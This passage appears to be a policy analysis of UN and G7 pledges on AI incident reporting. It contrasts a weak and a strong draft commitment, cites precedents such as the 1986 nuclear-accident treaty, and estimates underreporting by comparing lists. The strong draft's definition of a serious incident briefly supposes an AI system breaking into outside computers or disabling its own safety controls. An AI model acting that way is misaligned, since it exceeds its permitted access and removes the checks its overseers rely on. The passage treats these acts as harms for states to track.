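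These differences make the precedents a fair guide to pledges that require little, such as reporting accidents, but probably too optimistic a guide to more demanding ones. A 10 per cent chance of changing what states do seems realistic for other pledges on catastrophic risk. A UN text that limits AI capability would probably have a lower chance.

### One pledge, written two ways

Incident reporting is a good test because it already has support. G7 leaders discussed sharing information on incidents in June 2026, and Costa Rica wants countries to have compatible reporting systems before the 2027 Dialogue. A weak pledge might read:

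> We encourage states and companies, as appropriate, to share information on serious AI incidents, and invite the UN system to consider ways to support this within existing resources.

A strong one, with invented figures, might read:

> By 31 December 2028, each state will require AI developers on its territory to report any serious incident to a national authority within 72 hours of discovering it. An incident is serious if an AI system causes a death, enters outside computers without permission or disables its own safety controls. Authorities will send a summary to a UN registry within 30 days. The registry will receive $5 million a year from the assessed budget. Independent experts will check the reports and publish results for each country every year. The registry will close in 2032 unless states renew it.

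The strong version includes every design feature negotiators can write into a text. It also has an expiry date, which would give reformers some leverage.

Precise commitments are hard to write. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the Dialogue that the firm had tried to use AI to match different countries' rules and found that the same word meant different things. "Transparency" in one international standard means that a model's results can be explained, while in the EU's AI law it means keeping logs and other evidence. If countries defined "serious" differently, the reports they sent to the registry would not be comparable.

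Governments would probably adopt the weak version easily, and it would change little. Companies that already report incidents under California's law would continue, and others would have no new reason to start reporting. The UN's register of sustainable development partnerships works on similar terms, and most of its progress reports were badly overdue. The September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact has about an even chance of producing a sentence like the weak one, and less than a 5 per cent chance of producing anything close to the strong one. The G20 is a somewhat better place to try because it is smaller and includes both the United States and China, but it also works by consensus.

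The record is mixed on what would happen if states adopted the strong version. Excellent yearly reports on tuberculosis did not bring in the promised money. Under this pledge, however, reporting is most of what states would have to do, and a legislature can require it at little cost. Governments have also agreed on such rules quickly after a serious accident. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, they adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and it took effect a month later.

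Countries and companies can suffer for reporting honestly, though. When South Africa promptly announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region. An AI company that reports a breach may similarly lose customers, so the pledge would work better if the penalty for hiding an incident were clearly larger than the harm from admitting one. A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't cover incidents that a developer overlooks, as OpenAI at first did with the Hugging Face breach, so the registry should accept reports from victims too.

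To judge whether the pledge was working, the independent experts could look for incidents themselves and check how many were already in the registry. The number of reports alone would not show this, because a rise could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Suppose the registry holds 30 incidents, the experts find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Companies have then reported half of what the experts found. If the two lists are independent, the true total is about 60 (30 × 40 ÷ 20). In practice, dramatic incidents would be more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low.

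The precedents don't show whether governments would pass on reports that embarrass their own leading companies or expose weaknesses to a rival's military, because none of the summit texts since 1997 included a request like that. The precedents also don't show whether reporting would make AI safer. Experience in aviation suggests that it can, but aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and airlines can't easily hide a crash.
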